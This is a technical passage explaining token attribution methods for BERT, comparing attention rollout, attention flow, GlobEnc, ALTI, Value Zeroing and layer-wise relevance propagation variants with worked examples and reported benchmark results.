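With the 12 layers of BERT-base, a six-token review has about 363 million paths from [CLS] to each token. Matrix multiplication adds them up without listing them. If we start with the [CLS] row of the last layer and multiply it by one matrix at a time, each layer takes about $n^2$ multiplications for $n$ tokens. This matches the $O(d \cdot n^2)$ complexity that Abnar and Zuidema give for a network of depth $d$. A 20-token review needs roughly 4,400 multiplications, which is negligible compared with the forward pass.

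### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which uses the same mixed matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest flow the pipes can carry between the [CLS] position in the last layer and the token. A single path can carry only as much as the smallest weight along it, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

In the example, the path to "good" through the middle [CLS] position has capacities of 0.7 and 0.3, so it carries 0.3. The other two paths carry 0.05 and 0.25, which brings the score of "good" to 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.40 for "film" and 0.70 for [CLS]. The ranking is the same as with rollout, but the scores add up to 1.7 because attention flow calculates each token's maximum flow separately.

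Adding up the paths works here because no two of them share a pipe. In deeper networks, paths do share pipes, so a maximum-flow algorithm has to find the best way to use the shared capacity. Its running time is $O(d^2 \cdot n^4)$, so moving from a review of 20 tokens to a passage of 299 multiplies the running time by about 50,000, compared with about 220 for rollout.

Attention flow tends to spread the scores over a group of tokens, while rollout is more focused. Abnar and Zuidema consider flow more reliable, because both methods simplify the network so much that rollout's stricter arithmetic adds no accuracy. In one of their examples, BERT filled in a pronoun in "Mary convinced John of [MASK] love", and only attention flow was consistent with the pronoun BERT preferred.

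Attention flow also has a theoretical argument in its favor. In game theory, Shapley values divide a group's payoff by giving each member the average of what they add, over all the orders in which the members could join. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove that attention flows are Shapley values, at least within a layer, and that attention weights and leave-one-out scores cannot be, except in a degenerate case. They therefore recommend attention flow alongside more traditional explanations.

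*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) disputes this argument. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game, the amount one member adds can depend on whether another has already joined, so two members that deserve equal shares may receive unequal ones. The paper instead defines a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate maximum flows. Each member then adds its own flow whenever it joins, so that flow is its Shapley value. The paper acknowledges that this correspondence is trivial. Because the payoff is attention flow rather than the classifier's logit, the result doesn't show that the scores divide the logit fairly.

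### What rollout leaves out

Rollout would be exact for a network in which each layer only took an attention-weighted average of its input vectors and mixed the result in equal parts with those inputs. A token's score would then be the weight of its input vector in the final [CLS] vector. BERT differs from this network in several ways, each of which can change the ranking of tokens.

Rollout ignores the value vectors. If the value vector of "good" in layer 1 were a tenth as long as that of "film", the [CLS] row's weights of 0.6 for "good" and 0.2 for "film" would correspond to contributions of 0.06 and 0.2. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* cites evidence that for frequent tokens, larger attention weights tend to go with shorter value vectors, so rollout is likely to overrate these tokens.

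Averaging the heads treats their contributions as equal. If one head gives "good" a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, even if the layer's output matrix reduces the first head's output almost to zero. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads for simplicity and note that rollout also works on one head at a time.

The fixed weight of 0.5 for the residual connection is wrong if attention changes the vectors more in some layers than in others. Suppose attention supplied only a tenth of the output in layer 1 of the example, but half in layer 2. "Film" would then score 0.24 and "good" 0.11, the reverse of the standard result.

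*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements showing that a position's output in BERT depends mainly on its own previous vector. If so, an equal split overstates the mixing between tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that these measurements understate the mixing, because the previous vector already contains information from other tokens.

Rollout leaves out the effects of LayerNorm's learned scales and the feed-forward network. A few of the scales lie far from the rest, so a contribution concentrated in those dimensions can grow or shrink sharply. The feed-forward network can amplify or suppress the information that attention has gathered at a position.

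The calculation also stops before the classifier's matrix $W$. Swapping the two rows of $W$ in a sentiment classifier would reverse every prediction and leave every rollout score unchanged.

### The same ranking for every class

Rollout scores are never negative and add up to 1 for every input, regardless of the logit. A high score therefore means that a token received a large share of the attention, but the token may have supported the predicted class, opposed it or had no effect.

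In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) tested whether attribution methods distinguish between classes. For each text, they ranked the tokens by their scores for one class and again by their scores for another. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives averages for BERT-base classifiers on four sets of reviews.

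| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of the last layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention rollout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LRP through part of the network | 0.952 | 0.924 | 0.957 | 0.859 |
| LRP through the whole network | 0.732 | 0.629 | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| TransAtt | 0.153 | 0.135 | 0.342 | 0.061 |
| Contrast-CAT | < 0.05 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 |

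Rollout's correlation of 1.00 follows from its definition, so it would be the same for any classifier. TransAtt also uses rollout to combine the layers, but it first weights the attention matrices with relevance scores and with gradients of the chosen class. Its much lower correlations show that rollout's insensitivity to class comes from the contents of the matrices, since multiplying them can preserve class information.

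Han and colleagues treat values below 0.05 as a sign that a method works soundly. The test can identify a method that ignores the class, but passing it proves little, because random scores would also pass, with an average correlation of about 0. Some correlation may also be appropriate, because a word such as "but" can affect the evidence for both classes, and an unsigned method should then rank it highly for both.

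### Rows that become alike with depth

Multiplying many attention matrices can also erase the difference between [CLS] and the other positions. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows of the rollout matrix:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j \left| R_{ij} - R_{kj} \right|$$

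The coefficient is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. In the example, the [CLS] and "good" rows of $\hat{A}_1$ differ most, which gives a coefficient of 0.6.

Biccari and colleagues trained Transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, using one token per measurement. They averaged the rollout matrices over the test data and found a coefficient of 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. Accuracy hardly changed with depth.

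When the coefficient is this small, the [CLS] row of a classifier like BERT would be almost the same as the row for any other position. The scores would then show which tokens receive attention in general, and almost nothing specific to the vector the classifier uses.

The measured coefficients fall by about half with each added layer. Rollout would halve them exactly if all the rows within each attention matrix were identical, because the rows of the product would then differ only through the identity matrix, whose share halves with each layer. Similar rows are also plausible in BERT's upper layers, given the nearly uniform weights that Abnar and Zuidema saw in their small model. At the same rate, 12 layers would give a coefficient of about 0.0004, but Biccari and colleagues did not test BERT or any other language model.

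*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) reports a similar trend for products of individual heads' attention matrices, using 100 randomly sampled sequences of heads at each depth. As the head sequences grew longer, the products approached rank one, where all rows of an attention matrix are identical. The paper's intuitive explanation for why residual connections slow this down is that a path that skips a layer has one fewer matrix to multiply.

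The rows of a rollout matrix can be identical without being uniform. In the trained models of Biccari and colleagues, the average row differed from a uniform one by a total of 0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.018 in models with random weights. Training therefore affects which tokens score highly, but the scores are not necessarily a good guide to the prediction. Across all 72 measurements, the rollout ranking was almost uncorrelated with a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, although the two methods shared between half and three-quarters of their top six measurements on average.

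A rollout matrix can collapse even when the network's own vectors haven't. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.0022 for DINOv2-L, a 24-layer image model. Yet the model's vectors for different parts of an image work well for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth. If the rollout matrix described the model accurately, those vectors would be nearly interchangeable and neither task would be possible.

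The paper attributes the discrepancy to what rollout leaves out, including the value vectors, feed-forward networks and normalisation, and to its fixed residual weight of 0.5. There is a similar reason for caution with BERT, since Brunner and colleagues could still identify most input tokens from its last-layer vectors.

### Three repairs

Later methods keep the multiplication across layers but fill the matrices with better estimates of how much each position contributes to another.

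**GlobEnc** replaces attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that positions actually send to each other. If $W_O^h$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to head $h$, the vector from position $j$ to position $i$ is:

$$z_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h \, v_j^h \, W_O^h$$

This accounts for the value vectors and for differences between heads. For $i = j$, GlobEnc adds the old vector $x_i$, so the residual connection has its actual strength instead of a fixed 0.5. It then applies the layer's two LayerNorms to each contribution and takes the length of the result. GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward network's direct contribution because the network is nonlinear, so its output can't be divided exactly among the tokens.

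Modarressi and colleagues added these components one by one and compared the resulting scores with Gradient × Input, which multiplies each token's vector by the gradient of the target score. They used the length of that product, so both sets of scores were unsigned. The table shows the average Spearman rank correlation for BERT-base on sentiment (SST-2), sentence pairs (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

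| Contents of the layer matrices | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual fixed at 0.5 (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, estimated residual strength | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, residual fixed at 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
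| Same, with the first LayerNorm only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Same, with both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from including the value vectors and the residual connection. Adding only the first LayerNorm makes the description of the layer more complete but undoes the improvement, probably because the extreme scales in the two LayerNorms tend to counteract each other.

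These correlations measure agreement with another attribution method, so they are weak evidence of faithfulness. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* questions the use of gradients as a reference because gradient methods often disagree with each other. The correlations may also depend on the model and gradient measure. For a smaller version of BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, Abnar and Zuidema found a correlation of 0.13 between rollout and plain input gradients, which is low but not negative.

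**ALTI**, from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, also splits the output of the attention part into one vector per position, but it measures how close each vector is to the whole output. Let $y_i$ be the output at position $i$ after the first LayerNorm, and $t_{ij}$ the part of it that comes from position $j$. The contribution is:

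$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - t_{ij}\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - t_{ik}\|_1\right)}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers. Suppose two positions supply the vectors (4, 0) and (−1, 1), which add up to an output of (3, 1) with a norm of 4. The first vector is at a distance of 2 from the output and the second is at a distance of 4, so ALTI gives the first the entire contribution and the second 0. A method based on Euclidean length would give the second vector about a quarter of the total, although it mostly points away from the output. However, ALTI's score of 0 doesn't show that the second vector reduced the first number from 4 to 3.

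Ferrando and colleagues evaluated ALTI by removing tokens. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are removed, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the average drop when only those tokens remain, so a lower value is better. For BERT on SST-2, ALTI had a comprehensiveness of 0.317 and a sufficiency of 0.044, compared with 0.174 and 0.125 for GlobEnc. Plain rollout did worse than both methods.

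Most of ALTI's gain over length-based scores came from measuring how close vectors are to the output. ALTI's comprehensiveness on SST-2 was still 0.300 when Euclidean distance replaced the sum of absolute values, compared with 0.134 for a method that used the lengths of the same vectors. Adding the second LayerNorm barely changed ALTI's results, although it was essential to GlobEnc. The LayerNorm's extreme scales may affect closeness to the output less than they affect length.

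**Value Zeroing**, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces, also covers the feed-forward network. For each layer and each position $j$, it sets the value vectors of $j$ to zero in all heads and recalculates the layer's output. The contribution of $j$ to position $i$ is the cosine distance between the original and new outputs at $i$, which measures how much the vector's direction has changed. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change, whereas hiding a token with the attention mask makes the remaining weights grow.

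The paper tests the method on sentences in which one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for example, BERT should give "do" a higher probability than "does" because of "pictures". The scores come from the [MASK] row because the prediction depends on that position. In individual layers, raw attention weights identified the decisive word less well than random scores did, while Value Zeroing gave it more weight than the other methods for measuring context mixing.

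The paper combined each method's scores across layers by rollout, then compared the results with blank-out scores. The Spearman correlation for Value Zeroing was 0.26 with pre-trained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.19 for ALTI, −0.01 and −0.09 for GlobEnc, and slightly negative in both cases for raw attention weights.

GlobEnc's result is far below its correlations of more than 0.7 with Gradient × Input. The tasks and reference scores both differ, and a method can agree closely with one reference score and not at all with another. Even the best correlation, 0.31, leaves large differences in ranking. One likely reason is that blank-out measures the change in a particular answer's probability, while all three repairs stop at the last layer's vector. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI therefore can't explain each class separately. The same is true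 of GlobEnc and Value Zeroing.

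## How does layer-wise relevance propagation score a token?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit of one class and divides it among the values in the layer below. It then divides each share among the values in the next layer down, and continues until it reaches the input tokens. LRP's scores are signed and differ between classes because it starts at the classifier's matrix $W$, which attention rollout does not include. LRP needs one forward pass to record the network's internal values and one backward pass to distribute the logit.

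Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to show which pixels led an image classifier to its prediction. The name now covers a family of methods, because each kind of operation in a network needs its own rule for dividing a score. The rules for attention and LayerNorm are the hardest to choose, and the two main versions for Transformers, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, differ in these rules.

### Dividing a score in a linear layer

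The share of the target score that a number in the network receives is its relevance. LRP aims for conservation in every layer, so that the relevances always add up to the target score:

$$f(x) = \sum_j R_j^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(0)}$$

In BERT, each sum runs over the 768 numbers at every position. A token's attribution score is the sum of the 768 relevances at its input position. Wu and Ong instead summed the absolute values, which discards the signs and breaks conservation.

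A linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of each output in proportion to what each input added to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

The small positive number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose a network has the inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ and no biases. Its hidden layer computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 3$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and its output is $f = h_1 + 2h_2 = 5$. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, LRP works backwards as follows:

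| Relevance | To $x_1$ | To $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 at $h_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| 2 at $h_2$ | 4 | −2 |
| Total of 5 | 6 | −1 |

Removing each input in turn gives the same scores. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 5 to −1, which gives $x_1$ a score of 6. Setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output from 5 to 6, which gives $x_2$ a score of −1.

This agreement holds for every linear network without biases. If $v_j$ is the weight of $h_j$ in the output, the relevance of $h_j$ is $h_j v_j$. The rule then divides by $h_j$, which cancels and leaves:

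$$R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

The sum is the total weight of $x_i$ in the output, so setting $x_i$ to 0 lowers the output by exactly $R_i$. The same cancellation occurs with any number of linear layers.

Large contributions that nearly cancel can make the rule unstable. If two inputs contribute 4 and −3.99 to an output of 0.01, and that output has a relevance of 1, their shares are 400 and −399. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would halve both shares, but they would add up to 0.5 instead of 1. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore makes the scores more stable but conserves less of the relevance.

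In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found that the epsilon rule gives noisy results in image models, but they saw no such noise in language models. They kept the epsilon rule for language models and used a different rule for image models, one that favours contributions with the same sign as the output.

The feed-forward network also applies GELU to each number separately. Each output of GELU therefore depends on only one input, so the usual choice is the identity rule, which passes the output's relevance to that input unchanged.

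### Gradient × Input as a form of LRP

The gradient of the target score at $x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes as $x_i$ increases, and Gradient × Input multiplies this rate by $x_i$. As Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, explain, the chain rule of calculus turns this definition into a rule for passing relevance through any operation with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$:

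$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j} \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear layer, $\partial y_j / \partial x_i$ is the weight $w_{ij}$, so this is the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. Writing Gradient × Input in this form lets us check whether each operation in the network conserves relevance.

GELU fails the check. For an input of 1, it outputs about 0.84 and its slope is about 1.08, so the formula multiplies the relevance by 1.08/0.84, or about 1.29. For an input of −1, the factor is about −0.52, so the relevance changes sign and shrinks by almost half.

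The formula does not conserve relevance in an attention head, because the head multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the token vectors. For a simple product $ab$, the formula assigns the full relevance to $a$ and again to $b$, which doubles the total.

Ali and colleagues calculate the resulting error for a head whose matching scores $s_{ij}$ and token vectors $x_j$ both average to zero under the attention weights:

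$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum_i R(z_i) + 2 \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(s_i, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}$$

The covariance measures how much the matching scores and the token vectors vary together across tokens. It is unlikely to be zero, because the head computes the scores from those vectors. The extra term can be positive or negative, so Gradient × Input may overstate some heads and understate others.

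### The collapse at LayerNorm

LayerNorm causes a much larger error. Its core subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. For this core, Ali and colleagues prove that Gradient × Input changes the total relevance as follows:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_j R(y_j) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \sum_j R(y_j)$$

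Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant inside LayerNorm, unrelated to the one in the epsilon rule. With an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about a millionth of the total remains.

The collapse happens because LayerNorm cancels any change in the scale of its input. The vector (1, 1, 3, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so LayerNorm turns it into (−1, −1, 1, 1). Doubling the vector to (2, 2, 6, 6) doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Gradient × Input, summed over a vector, measures how fast the target score changes as the whole vector is scaled up. For a vector entering LayerNorm, this rate is almost zero.

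Individual relevances can still be large. Suppose the target score is three times the last output, so $f = 3$. The table shows each input's relevance under Gradient × Input and under the same calculation with the standard deviation treated as a constant.

| Method | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation held constant | −0.75 | −0.75 | −2.25 | 6.75 | 3 |

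Summing each token's relevances is therefore prone to the collapse. Taking the length of the token's relevance vector instead avoids the cancellation, and Modarressi and colleagues did this when they compared GlobEnc with Gradient × Input.

BERT-base has 24 LayerNorms in its 12 layers. Attention, GELU and the biases move the total away from zero again, but it no longer has much to do with the logit. The standard BERT code also normalises the sum of the token, position and segment embeddings before layer 1. Gradient × Input applied to that sum would give every token a score close to zero, so the researcher has to apply it after this LayerNorm.

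Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the model's output for many examples. On SST-2, the sums from Gradient × Input differed greatly from the output. In a second model, which classified handwritten digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the output.

In this proof, Ali and colleagues describe $N$, the number of values that LayerNorm averages, as the number of tokens. BERT instead normalises the 768 numbers at each position separately, so $N$ is 768. The collapse occurs in both cases, but in BERT it affects each position's vector separately. Taking $N$ as the number of tokens would also make relevance move between positions at LayerNorm, even though BERT's LayerNorm moves no information between them.

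### CP-LRP

Ali and colleagues' solution, which later work calls CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. This makes attention and LayerNorm linear, and the epsilon rule applies to both.

With constant weights, an attention head only adds up value vectors. The value at position $j$ receives relevance in proportion to what it supplied, separately for each of its 64 numbers:

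$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_{ij} v_j}{z_i} \, R(z_i)$$

The queries and keys receive nothing. For LayerNorm, with $\delta_{km}$ equal to 1 if $k = m$ and 0 otherwise, the rule is:

$$R(x_k) = \sum_m \frac{x_k \left(\delta_{km} - \frac{1}{N}\right)}{\sum_l x_l \left(\delta_{lm} - \frac{1}{N}\right)} \, R(y_m)$$

This is the calculation that gave a total of 3 in the table above.

Nobody has to program these formulas. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, has a function called `detach()` that keeps a value in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The procedure is:

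1. Apply `detach()` to the attention weights in every head and to the standard deviation in every LayerNorm.
2. Run the classifier and choose a logit. The output is the same as before.
3. Calculate the gradient of the logit at each input vector.
4. Multiply each gradient by its input vector, number by number, and add up the results for each token.

The library calculates gradients using the model's own LayerNorm, so the paper's description of $N$ has no effect on the scores.

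Ali and colleagues left GELU unchanged, so relevance passes through it by the Gradient × Input formula. A more complete version applies the identity rule by replacing $\mathrm{GELU}(z)$ with $z \cdot [\mathrm{GELU}(z)/z]$ and detaching the part in brackets. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first implementation to cover a whole Transformer appeared only in 2023. Two papers that both report CP-LRP results may therefore have used different rules in the feed-forward networks.

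When Ali and colleagues applied both of their rules on SST-2, the scores added up to roughly the output. The LayerNorm rule seems to matter more than the attention rule, because it alone produced more than half of the improvement over Gradient × Input in both of their tests on that dataset. One test restored tokens in order of relevance, and the other removed them.

They also used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after fine-tuning it for sentiment. They attributed the difference between the positive and negative logits to the input tokens and collected the scores of people's names. Female and male names had similar score distributions overall. Among individual names, "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed predictions most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed them towards negative. An unsigned method such as rollout could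 not have shown which direction each name pushed the prediction.

### AttnLRP

CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so it leaves out any effect a token has on those weights. In "a flightless comedy", for example, "comedy" might change the query at the [CLS] position so that [CLS] attends more to "##less". CP-LRP passes no relevance through the query, so "comedy" gets none for this effect.

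AttnLRP also sends relevance through the attention weights. It splits the relevance of each product $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ in a head's output equally between the weight and the value. Achtibat and colleagues derive this split from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero, so each factor gets half. In the earlier example of $f = x_1 x_2 x_3 = 24$, an equal split gives each input a score of 8, whereas leave-one-out gave each one 24.

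The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled product of query and key that the softmax turns into $\alpha_{ij}$, the rule is:

$$R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij} \left( R(\alpha_{ij}) - \alpha_{ij} \sum_m R(\alpha_{im}) \right)$$

Finally, $s_{ij}$ is itself a product, so the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ each receive half of its relevance.

Suppose that [CLS] attends to two tokens with softmax inputs of 2.1 and 1.0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values are single numbers, 2 and −2, so the head's output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If the output has a relevance of 1, the two methods distribute it as follows:

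| Destination | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First token, through its value | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| First token, through its key | 0 | 0.39 |
| Second token, through its value | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second token, through its key | 0 | −0.19 |
| [CLS], through its query | 0 | 0.21 |
| Absorbed in the softmax | 0 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AttnLRP gives both tokens smaller scores in this case and gives some relevance to [CLS]. In the upper layers, the [CLS] vector already contains information from the whole sentence, so relevance that reaches it there can still propagate down to other tokens.

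The softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because a softmax produces positive weights even if all its inputs are zero. They attribute the missing relevance to a hidden bias. The loss can be large. If both values in the example were 2, the weights would make no difference to the output, so the softmax rule would return 0 for both of its inputs, and the half of the relevance that AttnLRP sends to the weights would be lost.

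AttnLRP treats LayerNorm in the same way as CP-LRP. Arras and colleagues prove that AttnLRP can also run as a modified form of Gradient × Input. The softmax needs no change because Gradient × Input already gives AttnLRP's softmax rule. For each product $ab$, the program calculates $0.5\,ab + [0.5\,ab]$ and detaches the part in brackets, which halves the gradient without changing the output. The table compares the three methods.

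| Operation | Gradient × Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Epsilon rule | Epsilon rule | Epsilon rule |
| GELU | Gradient | Gradient or identity rule | Identity rule |
| LayerNorm | Gradient, so the total collapses | Standard deviation held constant | Standard deviation held constant |
| Weights times values | Full relevance to each | All to the values | Half to each |
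| Softmax | Gradient | No relevance arrives | Gradient |
| Queries times keys | Full relevance to each | No relevance arrives | Half to each |

Gradient × Input gives the same scores in any two networks that compute the same function. CP-LRP and AttnLRP may score two such networks differently, because their rules also depend on the intermediate steps of the computation. This dependence complicates You et al.'s comparison with leave-one-out.

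### Relevance lost to biases

A bias adds an amount to the output that doesn't come from any input. If the hidden number $h_1$ in the first example had a bias of 1, the output would rise from 5 to 6. The epsilon rule would still give the inputs scores of 6 and −1. These would still match the effect of removing each input, but they would add up to 5, and the remaining 1 would belong to the bias.

BERT has biases in the query, key and value layers, the layer that joins the attention heads, both feed-forward layers and the classifier. LayerNorm's learned shift also acts as a bias. Under CP-LRP, no relevance reaches the query and key biases. The other biases can receive positive or negative relevance, so the token scores may add up to less or more than the logit.

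Ali and colleagues observed only mild departures from conservation on SST-2 and thought biases were the likely cause. Arras and colleagues point out that the scores match the logit exactly only if all biases are zero, and they suggest setting them to zero to test an LRP implementation. For AttnLRP, a match would also require leaving out the softmax's hidden bias.

Achtibat and colleagues follow Bach and colleagues in treating biases as extra neurons. Relevance that goes to a bias is then still accounted for, although it belongs to no token. Distributing that relevance among the inputs instead would make the token scores add up to the logit, but dividing it equally ignores how much each input contributed and can make the calculation unstable.

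If the tokens' scores add up to less than the logit, their ranking can still be right, but a token's share of the total score differs from its share of the logit. For example, if the scores total 2.4 for a logit of 3.0, a score of 1.2 is half of the relevance that reached the tokens but only 40% of the logit.

### Earlier versions for Transformers

Ding and colleagues applied LRP to attention in 2017, in a study of machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita and colleagues adapted it to the Transformer to find out which attention heads mattered most. They stopped the calculation at the encoder layer they were studying, so it scored the heads but not the input tokens.

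In another paper, from 2021, Voita and colleagues propagated the relevance down to the tokens. They distributed the softmax's hidden bias equally among the inputs. Ding and colleagues had apparently used the identity rule for the softmax instead, and so did Chefer, Gur and Wolf in 2021.

Both choices can make the scores explode. A softmax input of 0 still produces a positive weight, and these rules may assign it some relevance, say 0.1. The next step down divides that relevance by the input's value plus the tiny $\varepsilon$. Because the input is 0, an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-9}$ gives a result of about $10^8$. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, where a language model answers a question about Mount Everest, the relevances reached about $10^{15}$ with both of these rules, compared with a range of −4 to 4 for CP-LRP and AttnLRP.

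Chefer and colleagues used LRP to find the relevance of each attention weight, combined that relevance with the class gradient and then applied rollout. Han and colleagues tested this method under the name TransAtt.

In a second paper from the same year, Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP and weighted the attention matrix $A$ with its gradient alone:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h \left( \nabla A_h \odot A_h \right)^+$$

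The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means negative entries become 0. This version gave more faithful results in layers that connect two different inputs, such as an image and a text.

Neither of Chefer and colleagues' methods divides the logit among the tokens. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the version with LRP approximates a squared relevance instead of a share of the output, and that the version without LRP ignores evidence against the predicted class. For example, "comedy" in "a flightless comedy" could not receive a negative score for the negative class. Both methods are therefore closer to rollout than to CP-LRP, although papers often list the first as a form of LRP.

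### Tests on BERT with a known answer

Achtibat and colleagues evaluated AttnLRP mainly on image models and on language models much larger than BERT. In one test, they measured how often the highest-scoring token was part of the annotated answer to a question. For Mixtral 8x7b, the rate was 96% with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. Mixtral contains additional layers with their own softmax, which CP-LRP handles poorly. For Flan-T5-XL, which uses only standard attention, the rates were 94% and 91%. BERT also uses standard attention, which suggests that the two methods would differ little on it too.

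Arras and colleagues tested both methods on BERT. They used 28,472 English sentences, averaging 30 tokens, in which BERT has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a hidden verb. Every sentence has at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the key to the cabinets". The target score was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and an attribution method was correct if it identified the verb's subject.

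The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, and what share of all positive relevance it received. "Gradient" uses only the size of the gradient, not the input's value.

| Method | BERT-base: in top two | BERT-base: share | BERT-large: in top two | BERT-large: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.260 | 0.641 | 0.224 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.208 | 0.560 | 0.187 |
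| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.245 | 0.555 | 0.177 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.292 | 0.095 | 0.212 | 0.077 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

The poor results for Gradient × Input are consistent with its problems at LayerNorm and in attention. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on both models, so passing relevance through the attention weights seems to help on this task. The plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP on BERT-base, though its scores have no sign and don't divide up the logit.

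AttnLRP was clearly better than CP-LRP at finding the subject on Llama 3, but CP-LRP found it more often on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families.

The test also assumes that BERT relied on the subject. This is reasonable, since the analysis covers only sentences in which BERT chose the right verb form despite the misleading noun. But other words, such as "these" in "these keys", can also show whether the subject is singular or plural. If BERT relied on such a word, a faithful method would score lower for highlighting it.

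Arras and colleagues also examined ALTI-Logit, an extension of ALTI that divides the logit among the tokens and feed-forward networks. It was the best method on GPT-2, but they did not adapt it to BERT. Adapting it would have required a substantial redesign, because its calculation assumes that LayerNorm comes before the attention part and the feed-forward network, whereas BERT applies it after them.

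### Relevance for positions

Each BERT input vector includes a position vector, which can receive relevance of its own. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier versions of LRP overlook it. For a model that adds position vectors to word vectors at the input, they apply the epsilon rule to the addition. If $E_i$ is the word vector, $P_i$ the position vector and $R(z_i)$ the relevance of their sum, the position receives:

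$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon} \, R(z_i)$$

If an entry is 0.6 in the word vector and 0.2 in the position vector, and their sum has a relevance of 0.4, the word gets 0.3 and the position 0.1. BERT's segment vector would take a share in the same way. Scoring a token from its word vector alone leaves out the other shares and violates conservation.

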